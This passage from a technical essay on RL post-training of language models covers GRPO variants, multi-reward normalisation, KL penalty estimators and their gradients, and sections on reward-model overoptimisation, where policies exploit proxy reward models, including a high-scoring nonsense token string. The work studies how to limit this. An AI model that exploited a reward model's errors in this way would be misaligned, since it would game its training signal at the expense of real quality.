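These formulas assume very large groups. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) works out the reward part of the update for groups of realistic size. If k of G answers are correct, the length of this part is √(k(G−k))/G times a contrast between the correct and incorrect answers. At a 5% pass rate, the factor √(k(G−k))/G averages only 54% as large in groups of 8 as in very large groups. In two-thirds of such groups of 8, every answer is wrong, so the KL penalty acts alone.

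That changes the comparison. The true gradient of the pass rate is p(1−p) times the same contrast, so the average penalty in reward points is β × p(1−p) divided by the average σ:

| Pass rate | Very large groups | Groups of 16 | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50β | 0.52β | 0.54β |
| 5% | 0.22β | 0.31β | 0.40β |
| 1% | 0.10β | 0.27β | 0.38β |

At a group size of 8, the penalty on a 5% prompt is about a quarter weaker than on a 50% prompt, whereas under the simple formula it would be more than half weaker. The result also depends on keeping the unanimous groups, which DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards. In a run that still had a KL penalty, discarding them would also remove their share of the penalty and lower the 5% figure for groups of 8 to 0.14β.

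Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by σ biases training towards questions that are too easy or too hard. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, only subtracts the mean. They assume β = 0, so in their setting the division affects only the balance between questions. In a run with a KL penalty, switching to Dr. GRPO at the same β also strengthens the penalty relative to the reward. It doubles on a prompt with a 50% success rate and, with large groups, becomes 4.6 times as strong on a prompt with a 5% success rate.

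It is unclear whether the extra weight on extreme questions is harmful. GRPO's update is proportional to σ, so an evenly split group still produces the largest update. Dr. GRPO's is proportional to σ², which favours the middle even more. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with known solve rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that dividing by σ raises the share of the gradient going to extreme prompts from 13.9% to 24.7%. In their simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) tried a compromise that uses one running σ for all questions, on models that answer questions about images. The difference from GRPO's scale was within the variation between random seeds.

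### Rewards with several components

Many projects add up several rewards, for instance one for correctness and one for brevity. Each reward has an explicit weight, but its scale acts as a second, implicit weight. de Langis, Koo and Kang (2024), in *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to write text that was both negative and informal, using the scores of two classifiers with equal weights. When the reward was the classifiers' probabilities, 38.5% of the outputs had both styles. Raw logits gave 52.7%, and votes of +1 or −1 gave 56.8%. The total scale of the reward probably contributed to these differences, along with the balance between styles, because the runs also had a KL penalty and a probability can vary by at most 1, while a vote can vary by 2.

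Normalising the weighted sum within each group, as GRPO does, cancels a component's weight whenever only that component varies within the group. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and brevity a weight of 0.1, and the policy gives four wrong answers to a hard question, two short and two long. The short answers each total 0.1 and the long ones 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the advantages are +1 for the short answers and −1 for the long ones. A brevity weight of 1 or 0.001 would give the same advantages.

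*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, describes a related loss of information. With two responses and two right-or-wrong rewards, totals of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, although the better response met only one criterion in the first case and both in the second. The paper's method normalises each reward component separately within the group, multiplies the results by their weights, adds them, and rescales the sum over the whole batch. In the example with four wrong answers, correctness would contribute nothing and brevity would contribute ±0.1 before the final rescaling, so normalising within the group would not cancel brevity's weight.

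In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the right format. Averaged over five runs, GDPO raised accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. GRPO without the division by σ reached 29.3% accuracy and produced no correctly formatted outputs. The difference in scale between the rewards probably explains this, since correctness ran from −3 to 3 and format only from 0 to 1, so the format reward had little influence on the raw sum. The same cancellation that erases weights helped here, because GRPO's division can raise the format reward to full strength in groups where the answers are equally correct.

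Even with separate normalisation, changing a reward's weight did not reliably change the policy's behaviour. In an experiment on maths problems, Liu, Dong and colleagues gave a second reward for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. Cutting its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, by no more than 1.3 percentage points under either method. The share clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25. Brevity is much easier to learn than mathematics, and a smaller model trained with either method earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps. If a policy can satisfy both rewards at once, the best policy does so whatever their weights, so the weights affect the outcome only where the rewards conflict.

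Changing the reward itself worked better. The team made the length reward conditional on a correct answer, which removes the incentive to give short, wrong answers. The 7-billion-parameter model started at 55.4% on AIME and fell to 53.1% after GDPO with the plain length reward. With the conditional reward it reached 57.7%, while the share of over-long answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the original 85.6%. Lowering the length weight now steadily increased the share of long answers, as expected.

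Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, had less success with separate normalisation. He applied his own method, also called GDPO, to a search agent with five reward components, including answer quality, grounding in sources and search cost. None of the four versions he tried beat his earlier recipe, which used a single combined reward that depended on correctness. He blames correlation between the components, because better searching tends to improve grounding but also raises search cost, so the normalised signals partly cancel. One version was unstable or crashed and another ran out of memory, which weakens the evidence against separate normalisation. For the last version, he also gives a simpler explanation, that the answer-quality signal became diluted. Normalisation can cause this directly because it gives every component the same spread, so answer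 quality counts no more than any other component unless it has a larger weight. The approach can still be used for search tasks, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses NVIDIA's version of GDPO to train a search agent.

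## The reference penalty when the reward is a learned model

A learned reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data, and reinforcement learning steadily moves the policy away from that text. Engineers usually guard against this with a penalty for KL divergence from the reference model. They use it to keep responses where the reward model's scores are reliable, to keep the text coherent, and to preserve the abilities the policy had before training, though it is much more effective for some of these purposes than for others.

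### Wrong answers and nonsense

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give an example of overoptimisation, in which a reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. They asked a language model the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", sampled many answers and kept the one that a small reward model scored highest. They used a much larger reward model's score as the measure of true quality. Of ten answers, the one that scored highest with the small model was a sponge, at 0.23, and the large model scored it at 0.48. Of a hundred, it was a tornado, which scored 0.90 with the small model and −0.34 with the large one. Results for a single question are noisy (the answer kept from 30,000 was a pothole, which the large model scored at 0.55), so the decline is clear only as an average over many questions.

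Incoherent text that scores highly is easier to prevent than fluent text that does. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for token strings that Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, would score highly. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for text from the chat model Llama 2. Its log-probability under Llama 2 was −1,340, or about −10 per token, roughly the same as for random tokens. A policy that always produced this string would gain 1.9 points of reward at a divergence of 1,340 nats, so the penalty would exceed the gain for any β above 0.0014. Fluent text that the reward model scores highly has a far smaller divergence, so the size of β matters more.

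### Human ratings at different values of β

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* contains the best-known sweep of β against human judgement. Contractors rated responses from 1 to 7. The ratings were poor at β = 0 and β = 2, and best around 0.01 to 0.02. The team used 0.02 for its main models.

If one response scores one point higher than another, the formula for the ideal policy multiplies the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model by only 1.65 when β = 2, which leaves little room to improve. When β = 0.02, it multiplies the ratio by e⁵⁰, so the ideal policy would almost always give the highest-scoring response.

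The model that the contractors liked was almost certainly far from that ideal. Training lasted 256,000 episodes, with one pass over each batch. The sweep therefore shows which β gives a good model after a run of about that length, and a much longer run might need a larger β. A β of about this size can also fail, as 0.05 did in some of Huang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter runs.

### Early stopping by another name

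Gao and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Measuring overoptimisation precisely would have taken more human judgements than they could afford, so they replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter model, and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs. They then used PPO to maximise the proxy's score while tracking the gold score, which they did not use to train the policy.

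The gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curve fitted

gold score = d (a − b ln d),

where a and b are constants for a given reward model. It peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1).

In one set of runs, the team varied β while using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score followed the same curve against the policy's divergence for every β. A larger β made a run settle earlier on that curve, so the team compares the penalty to early stopping. They set β to zero in all their other experiments because the penalty also widened the gap between the proxy score and the gold score.

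The coefficient β would act this way because the proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d, while the penalty grows with d². If the score equals s × d, the penalised objective is s × d − βd², which is highest at d = s/(2β). Halving β therefore doubles d and quadruples the divergence, d², at which the run settles. The table uses the invented constants s = 1, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3.

| β | Divergence where the run settles (nats) | Proxy score | Gold score |
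|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.07 | 51 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.03 | 278 | 16.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.02 | 625 | 25.0 | −1.6 |

The gold score has a clear optimum in β, like InstructGPT's human ratings. But a run with no penalty would reach the same peak of 2.2 at 55 nats, and stopping it there would give an equally good model.

The two findings are compatible because the InstructGPT sweep compared models with different β at the end of training, while Gao and colleagues compared models at equal divergence. By the end of training, a model with no penalty may be well past the peak, and one with β = 2 has barely moved from its starting point. One value of β will therefore be best for a run of fixed length, even if no value improves the underlying curve.

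With a large enough β, the divergence from the reference levels off, so a few thousand extra steps do little harm. Without a penalty, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, and someone has to notice when quality peaks. But finding the right β takes several runs, whereas a single run without a penalty passes through a range of divergences, and testing its saved checkpoints shows where quality was highest. Both approaches need a measure of quality other than the reward model's score.

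The penalty can widen the gap between the proxy and gold scores because it pushes the policy towards the highest proxy score available at each divergence. The objective doesn't include the gold score, so any nats the policy doesn't use elsewhere can go towards exploiting the proxy's errors.

I would not treat the result as settled for all of RLHF, and neither do Gao and colleagues. They mostly used default PPO settings and saw signs that this finding in particular was sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO's clipping also slows the drift from the reference model, and they could not explain why clipping seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty. The gold model is itself a reward model with the same architecture as the proxies, so text that both overrate would count as a success. A human rater might mark that text down, in which case a penalty that prevented it would have a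 benefit that the simulation cannot measure.

Larger proxy reward models and more training comparisons both led to higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Surprisingly, gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

### Distance and reliability

If β mainly sets how far the policy moves from the reference, its usefulness depends on how well that distance predicts the reward model's errors. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* that distance predicts these errors poorly. They used a similar simulation, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter policy, and trained each proxy both to score responses and to predict the next token in its own training data. A near-zero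 probability for a token is a sign that the response is unlike any the proxy learned to score.

They collected the responses from three PPO runs and paired each one with the initial model's response to the same prompt. When a response contained no unfamiliar tokens, the proxy chose the same winner as the gold model in 76%, 72% and 75% of pairs. When it contained at least one, agreement fell to 58%, 62% and 59%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The share of responses with unfamiliar tokens grew during training. Long responses have more chances to include an unfamiliar token, so length may explain part of the difference.

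A KL penalty applies to every departure from the reference model, whether or not the reward model can score the result accurately. Suppose the preference data contains many good answers in a style that the reference model rarely uses. The reward model can score that style accurately, but the policy incurs a large penalty for adopting it. A response unlike those in the preference data incurs very little penalty if it is only slightly improbable under the reference model.

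Dai and colleagues' method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), acts on the value network instead. When the policy picks an unfamiliar token, BSPO trains the value network to predict −15 for the point in the response that the token leads to, which is lower than any real value. The token's advantage then drops sharply, and the policy learns to avoid it. Familiar tokens keep their ordinary targets.

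The team compared BSPO with KL penalties of several strengths. With the penalties, the gold score rose consistently only near the reference model, while with BSPO it kept rising at larger divergences. Quality at a given divergence therefore depends on the direction in which the policy has moved, which qualifies the single curve found by Gao and colleagues. They saw something related when they compared PPO with picking the best of many samples. PPO diverged far more from the reference model for a similar gain, and they warn against using divergence to compare different methods.

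Dai and colleagues also ran a test with GPT-4o as the judge in place of a gold model. After 158 steps, the judge preferred BSPO's responses to the initial model's 62% of the time. Plain PPO's rate fell from 51% at 79 steps to 47% at 158. The test had no run with a KL penalty, so it supports BSPO without showing that it beats a well-chosen β. BSPO also has its own setting, the probability below which a token counts as unfamiliar. Thresholds from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ worked, while 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ gave slower improvement. The published algorithm keeps a KL penalty term, since the two methods can work together.

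### High reward at almost no divergence

A policy can also exploit a reward model while staying very close to the reference model. Kwa and colleagues prove that this is possible when the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function.

Suppose that a response from the reference model scores above t with probability 1/t³. Now construct a policy that is identical except that it gives such responses with probability 10/t. Its average reward is higher by roughly 10 or more, because it earns at least t on a fraction 10/t of occasions. The divergence is about

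(10/t) × ln( (10/t) / (1/t³) ) = (10/t) × ln(10t²).

The divergence is 0.02 nats for t = 10,000 and 0.0003 nats for t = 1,000,000. It approaches zero because the factor in front of the logarithm shrinks faster than the logarithm grows. The gain stays the same, so for any fixed β it exceeds the penalty once t is large enough.

The same method fails when the tail is light. If the probability of scoring above t is e^(−t), the logarithm grows in proportion to t, and the divergence stays near 10 nats however large t becomes.

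When the extreme scores are errors, the policy in this construction can earn unlimited reward while being no more useful than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their theorem shows that such policies exist, but not whether training would find one. They think training is more likely to do so when engineers adjust β to hold the divergence at a target.

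The reward models they examined do not seem to have this problem. Starling's scores on 16,000 sequences generated by Llama 2 looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed, as did a smaller model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores on random tokens were more ambiguous. The high-scoring nonsense string also suggests that the problem is absent, because a policy that used it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points of reward and add 13 nats of divergence. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it could have missed a heavier tail. A bounded reward removes the danger altogether, which is an argument for the reward clipping that Zheng and colleagues recommend.

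Kwa and colleagues also prove that lowering β towards zero raises the ideal policy's true quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. But the gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' runs. Either the errors of the OpenAI reward models in those runs had heavier tails than those of the open models, or the errors depend on quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is more likely.

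Dependence could do this if, for example, a reward model is accurate on very good and very bad responses but noisy on average ones. Even if its errors cancel out at every level of quality, when the noise is large enough the highest scores will go almost entirely to average responses whose errors happened to be large and positive.

### Changing the reward instead

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave out the explicit KL penalty and correct the reward instead. They assume that the true rewards for a prompt may differ from the reward model's scores by up to δ in total across all responses. They seek the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how far the policy's average true reward falls below that of the best policy for the same true rewards.

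Suppose two responses score 1 and 0.8. If δ is below 0.2, no allowed error can reverse their order, so the regret method always gives the first. At δ = 1, it hedges, giving the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.02 and a reference model that gives both responses equal probability, the first is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the second.

In the training algorithm, this becomes a bonus for sampled responses that score well but that the policy rarely gives. As δ grows, the ideal policy gets closer to giving every possible response, including nonsense, equal probability. A large entropy bonus carries the same risk. Calculating the bonus only from sampled responses probably limits this risk in practice.

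The gold score peaked at 1.43 with the best version of this method, against 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. A more pessimistic method that maximises the worst-case reward, with no comparison to the best policy, reached only 0.79. Because these scores are each run's peak, the improvement cannot come merely from stopping at a better moment. Wang and colleagues still use KL divergence to measure drift and set δ during training.

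### Preserving abilities

Training InstructGPT with human feedback damaged some of GPT-3's abilities. The table gives few-shot scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests common-sense text completion.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Fine-tuned on demonstrations | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
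| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The losses under PPO occurred despite a KL penalty with β = 0.02. The last column shows the team's remedy, which adds

γ × average log-probability of text from GPT-3's pretraining data

to the objective, with γ = 27.8.

The InstructGPT team also tested whether a larger β could replace the pretraining mix. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they set γ to zero and raised β as far as 2.0, a hundred times the default. They used the original GPT-3 as the reference model, so the penalty pulled towards the model whose abilities they wanted to keep. Performance on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward on validation prompts fell substantially. With the pretraining mix, any γ of 20 or more restored performance on both benchmarks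 for the same model. The reward fell only slightly at a suitable γ, and human ratings hardly changed with the exact value of γ. A γ of 27.8 worked at every model size.

The likely reason is that the KL penalty acts only on the prompts used in training. Those came from OpenAI's customers, and by the team's count only 2.6% of them included a question about a supplied text, the task SQuADv2 tests. A policy can match the reference model closely on requests for stories and advice while its reading comprehension deteriorates. Pretraining text is much more varied than these prompts.

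The team mixed in eight pretraining examples for every training episode, which doubled the training time. With four, the policy often became steadily worse at predicting pretraining text. Preliminary runs with 32 got better human ratings but took several times as long. Even with the mix, scores on SQuADv2 and DROP fell slightly below GPT-3's again when the team doubled the length of training. The mix also made PPO less sensitive to the learning rate.

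A cheaper method may work better still. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, averaged the weights of the model before and after reinforcement learning:

averaged weights = (1 − w) × weights before + w × weights after,

with w between 0 and 1. Using a 3-billion-parameter model, they compared this with PPO at KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A larger coefficient reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging kept more of the old abilities for the same reward. It is also easier to tune, because each β needs its own training run, while an engineer can try many values of w on one pair of saved models.

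Averaging also beat a pretraining mix on common-sense questions and translation, though not on reading comprehension, which the InstructGPT team had used to choose γ. Even the largest mix contained only 400 million tokens, about 0.03% of the pretraining data, so Lin and colleagues suspect it covered some abilities thinly. They attribute the success of averaging to the lower layers, where ordinary language tasks and the new training can share features. When they averaged only those layers, both the reward and the benchmark scores improved.

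Their comparison measures forgetting against the reward model's score, so it doesn't show whether averaging prevents overoptimisation. Averaging happens after the reward model has already shaped the trained weights.

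## How the reference penalty is computed and where it enters

Training code can't measure the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model exactly, so it estimates the divergence from sampled responses. It multiplies the estimate by the coefficient β and applies the result as a penalty in either the reward or the loss. At the same β, the common combinations of estimator and placement differ greatly in how strongly they pull the policy towards the reference model, and one of them exerts no pull.

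### Why the divergence has to be estimated

The KL divergence is a sum over every response the policy could give. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible responses of 1,000 tokens, too many to add up one by one. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) doubt that there is an efficient way to compute the sum exactly for neural language models, because the exact calculation is already hard for some far simpler models.

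The divergence at a single position is easy to compute. Given the text so far, each model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the divergence is a sum over those tokens, with only 100,000 terms. The divergence between whole responses is the sum of these per-position divergences, averaged over the policy's own responses. Only the text before each position has to be sampled, because the divergence at that position can then be computed from the full vocabulary. Most code samples the next token as well, and estimates the divergence from the probabilities the two models assign to that token.

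### Three estimators

The usual estimators come from a blog post by Schulman (2020), *Approximating KL Divergence*. Write s for the sampled token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy, π₀/π. Then

k1 = −log s = log(π/π₀),

k2 = ½ (log s)²,

k3 = s − 1 − log s.

k1 is the definition of the divergence applied to one sample. k3 adds s − 1, which averages zero over the policy's samples, since Σ π × (π₀/π) = Σ π₀ = 1. The addition leaves the average alone and prevents negative values, because log s never exceeds s − 1. k2 is slightly wrong on average, but close when the two models are similar.

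Take a position with two possible tokens, where the policy splits 50/50 and the reference model splits 90/10. The true divergence is 0.511 nats.

| Estimator | If the policy samples token 1 | If it samples token 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.588 | 1.609 | 0.511 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.734 |
| k3 | 0.212 | 0.809 | 0.511 |

Here k3 has a standard deviation of 0.30, compared with 1.10 for k1. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes GRPO's use of k3 to this lower variance and to k3 never being negative.

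k3 can also have a higher variance than k1. If the policy splits 99/1 and the reference model 50/50, token 2 has s = 50 and a k3 of 45, and the standard deviation is 4.5 for k3 and 0.46 for k1. Amini and colleagues observed the same problem in GPT-2 models trained to write positive film reviews, where k3's variance could grow without limit. They compute the divergence at each position exactly, which never has a higher variance than k1 and gives 0.511 every time in the earlier two-token case. Training with the matching gradient made their runs more consistent than training with k1's gradient, and more often produced models on the frontier of reward against divergence.

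### Why a correct estimate can have a wrong gradient

Training uses the gradient of the penalty, and an estimator with the right average value need not have the right average gradient. For any estimator k, the product rule gives

∇ Σ π k = Σ π k ∇log π + Σ π ∇k.

The correct gradient of the penalty is the sum of two parts. The first reflects changes in how often the policy samples each token, and the second reflects changes in the penalty estimate for a given token. Putting the penalty in the reward gives only the first part, because reinforcement learning treats the reward as a fixed number. Putting it in the loss gives only the second, because automatic differentiation does not account for the sampling.

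For k1, the second part is the average of ∇log π, which is zero for the same reason that a baseline doesn't bias the policy's update. Putting k1 in the reward therefore gives the whole gradient, while putting it in the loss adds only noise. For k3, both parts contribute to the gradient, so putting it only in the reward or only in the loss gives the wrong gradient.

In the two-token case, the policy computes its probabilities from two scores, called logits. Raising the first logit changes the log-probability of token 1 at a rate of 0.5 and that of token 2 at −0.5. With k1 in the reward, the average gradient is

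0.5 × (−0.588) × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.609 × (−0.5) = −0.549.

Training moves against the gradient of a penalty, so a negative gradient raises the first logit and moves the policy towards the reference model's 90%. The table repeats the calculation for each setting, and for the 99/1 policy with a 50/50 reference model, where a positive gradient moves the policy back towards the reference model.

| Estimator and placement | Policy 50/50, reference 90/10 | Policy 99/1, reference 50/50 |
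|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward (correct) | −0.549 | +0.045 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in the loss | −0.40 | +0.49 |
| k3 in the reward | −0.15 | −0.44 |

The same β thus gives four different pulls. In the first case, matching the correct gradient would take a β 1.37 times as large for k3 in the loss and 3.7 times as large for k3 in the reward. No fixed conversion works, because in the second case k3 in the loss pulls 11 times too hard and k3 in the reward pushes the policy further from the reference model. This happens with k3 in the reward because the policy receives a penalty of 45 whenever it samples token 2, which makes it sample token 2 even less.

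At a single position, k3 in the loss gives the gradient of KL(π₀ ‖ π), which is the original divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀), with the two models swapped. k3 in the reward gives the gradient of the original divergence minus the gradient of the swapped one. These gradients nearly cancel when the policy is close to the reference model, so k3 in the reward exerts almost no restoring force toward the reference there. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) calls the swapped version the reverse KL, while most other papers call it the forward KL.

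Tang and Munos regard any useful effect of k3 in the loss as an accident. The whole pull comes from the term s − 1, which was added to reduce noise. Doubling that term would double the pull but leave the average estimate unchanged. Unlike k3, k2 has a biased value but a correct gradient. The derivative of ½ (log s)² is k1 × ∇log π, so k2 in the loss gives −0.549 in the first case, just like k1 in the reward. Kezhao Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, likewise argue for choosing the penalty by its gradient.

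### What k3 in the loss optimises

Swapping the divergence also changes the ideal policy. For a choice between complete responses, Tang and Munos give it as

π(y) = β π₀(y) / (μ − r(y)),

where the constant μ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Apply this to the earlier example of three responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and reference probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. At β = 0.5 the ordinary penalty leads to 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52, and the swapped one to 0.17, 0.12 and 0.71. The swapped penalty puts more probability on both the best response and the worst.

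At β = 0.1 the difference is larger. The worst response has a probability of about 3 in 100 million under the ordinary penalty and 3.5% under the swapped one. As β shrinks, the first probability falls exponentially, while the second falls only in proportion to β.

Computing the penalty token by token in the loss introduces a separate error, because the gradient omits each token's effect on divergence later in the response. Suppose the policy and the reference model both give tokens A and B a 50% chance of coming first. The two models assign the same probabilities to everything after A, but diverge by 2 nats after B. Choosing B less often would reduce the total divergence, and the correct gradient on B's logit is 0.5. The token-by-token loss gives a gradient of zero there because it treats earlier tokens as fixed when penalizing later ones. Tang and Munos therefore describe such losses as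 giving a partial gradient at best, even with the right estimator. A penalty in the reward avoids this problem as long as each token's update includes the penalties on later tokens.

The effect of these errors depends on how far the policy moves from the reference model. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on maths problems at β = 0.001, using either k3 in the loss or the correct token-level gradient. The two runs produced similar curves of reward against divergence, probably because the original and swapped divergences are nearly equal when the policy stays close to the reference model. The run with k1 in the loss gained the least reward for a given divergence, as expected of a penalty with no effect.

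They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the divergence alone. The policy started far from its target, and using k3 in the loss reduced the intended divergence only a little. The correct token-level gradient reduced it steadily, and gradients that included later tokens reduced it faster.

### Four settings in full training runs

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues ran the most complete comparison in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, using a checkable reward. They always sampled from the current policy, with five responses per prompt, and tested β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

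| Estimator and placement | Result |
|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Unstable at several values of β |
| k3 in the loss | Stable |
| k3 in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β |

With k1 in the loss, Llama's training was stable only at β = 0.1. Qwen's was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, and the paper's text and figure caption differ on the values in between. Where training was stable, the results resembled a run with no penalty. Shah and colleagues suggest that noise in the gradient causes the instability, since the gradient is zero on average but not for individual samples.

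They attribute the collapses with k3 in the reward to high bias and variance. The 99/1 policy in the table above suggests a more specific mechanism. Training on checkable answers usually concentrates the policy, and k3 in the reward can then push it away from the reference model, more strongly when β is larger.

Of the two stable settings, k1 in the reward outperformed k3 in the loss for both models. At β = 0.05, after 250 steps, Qwen scored 6.21% higher in relative terms on two maths tests and 19.06% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were unlike its training data. Llama's relative gains were 15.94% on maths and 3.65% on science, so the advantage was larger on unfamiliar tasks only for Qwen.

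Shah and colleagues conclude that unbiased gradients should be the default, but their comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of a correct gradient from the effect of a weaker penalty. Lower values of β gave better results with both settings, and k3 in the loss can pull the policy toward the reference much harder than k1 in the reward at the same β. So k3 in the loss might have scored lower simply because its penalty was stronger. The measurements are consistent with this, since the swapped divergence stayed lower and the policy kept more entropy with k3 in the loss. Shah and colleagues say these measurements don't directly explain the difference in performance.

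Another of their experiments put the penalty in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both parts of the gradient. With Qwen at β = 0.1, k1 in both places, k3 in both places and k1 in the reward alone performed similarly, and all beat k3 in the loss. That supports the gradient analysis, but the three better settings also share the same average strength, so a fairer test would compare the settings at equal divergence, or each at its own best β. Tang and Munos's curves come closest to such a test and show little difference, though at a β a hundred times smaller.

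On a code-reasoning task, a newer 4-billion-parameter Qwen model performed best with no penalty. The argument for k1 in the reward therefore concerns how to apply a penalty, not whether checkable rewards need one.

### Responses from an older policy

Many runs make several updates on one batch of responses. Others save time through asynchronous training, in which an older copy of the policy generates responses while training continues. In both cases, the tokens no longer come from the policy being updated. According to PyTorch's documentation for its k3 function, the result then doesn't estimate either direction of the KL divergence.

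In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that GRPO corrects for old samples in its reward term but not in its KL term. They fix this by multiplying k3 by ρ, the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when it was sampled. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes using the same correction to train one of DeepSeek's large open models.

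The ratio does more than reweight old samples. It depends on the policy's parameters, so automatic differentiation now supplies the missing part of the gradient too:

∇(ρ k3) = ρ (k3 + 1 − s) ∇log π = ρ × k1 × ∇log π.

On the first pass over a batch, ρ equals 1 but its gradient is not zero, so the correction changes the update even when the samples are fresh. In the two-token case, the correction adds the −0.15 from reward placement to the −0.40 from loss placement, which gives the correct −0.549.

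The terms in s also cancel, which addresses a problem DeepSeek's team had seen in practice. Suppose a token has a probability of 50% under the reference model and 0.1% under the policy. Uncorrected k3 in the loss multiplies that token's gradient by 499, whereas the corrected version multiplies it by log 500, or 6.2. The team blames the large multipliers for noisy updates that gradually degrade the policy's responses and destabilise training.

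This is still a token-by-token loss, so it ignores how a token affects later divergence. Correcting the full divergence would require multiplying the ratios of all tokens in a response, and Shah and colleagues warn that this product is very noisy for long responses.

Zhang and colleagues' method reached a best score of 52.1% on the 2025 AIME competition, against 47.4% for DAPO and 40.6% for GRPO. The method also changes the clipping rule and periodically updates the reference model, so the improvement can't be attributed to the KL correction alone. Neither direction of the divergence was better in both years, since a variant with the original divergence did best on the 2025 problems and one with the swapped divergence did best on the 2024 problems.

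Shah and colleagues tested the uncorrected settings in asynchronous training at β = 0.005. They trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, at three levels of delay, and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at one level. Training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, and unstable with no penalty, k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward. On MATH and the related tests, k1 in the reward again beat k3 in the loss. A small penalty can therefore be useful in asynchronous training, even where it lowers scores in ordinary training, because it limits the damage from outdated samples.

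### Whole-response estimates and clipping

The formulas for k1, k2 and k3 can also use the probability of a whole response. k1 is unaffected, since the logarithms of the token ratios add up. But k3 can become very large, because s is then a product of many ratios. If the reference model gives a response 20 nats more log-probability than the policy does, s is e²⁰, so k3 is about 485 million. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses k2 to avoid this problem in models that don't write from left to right and so lack ordinary token probabilities. k2 grows only with the square of the log-ratio and is 200 in the same case. In a comparison on Sudoku puzzles, k2 was the estimator that allowed stable learning.

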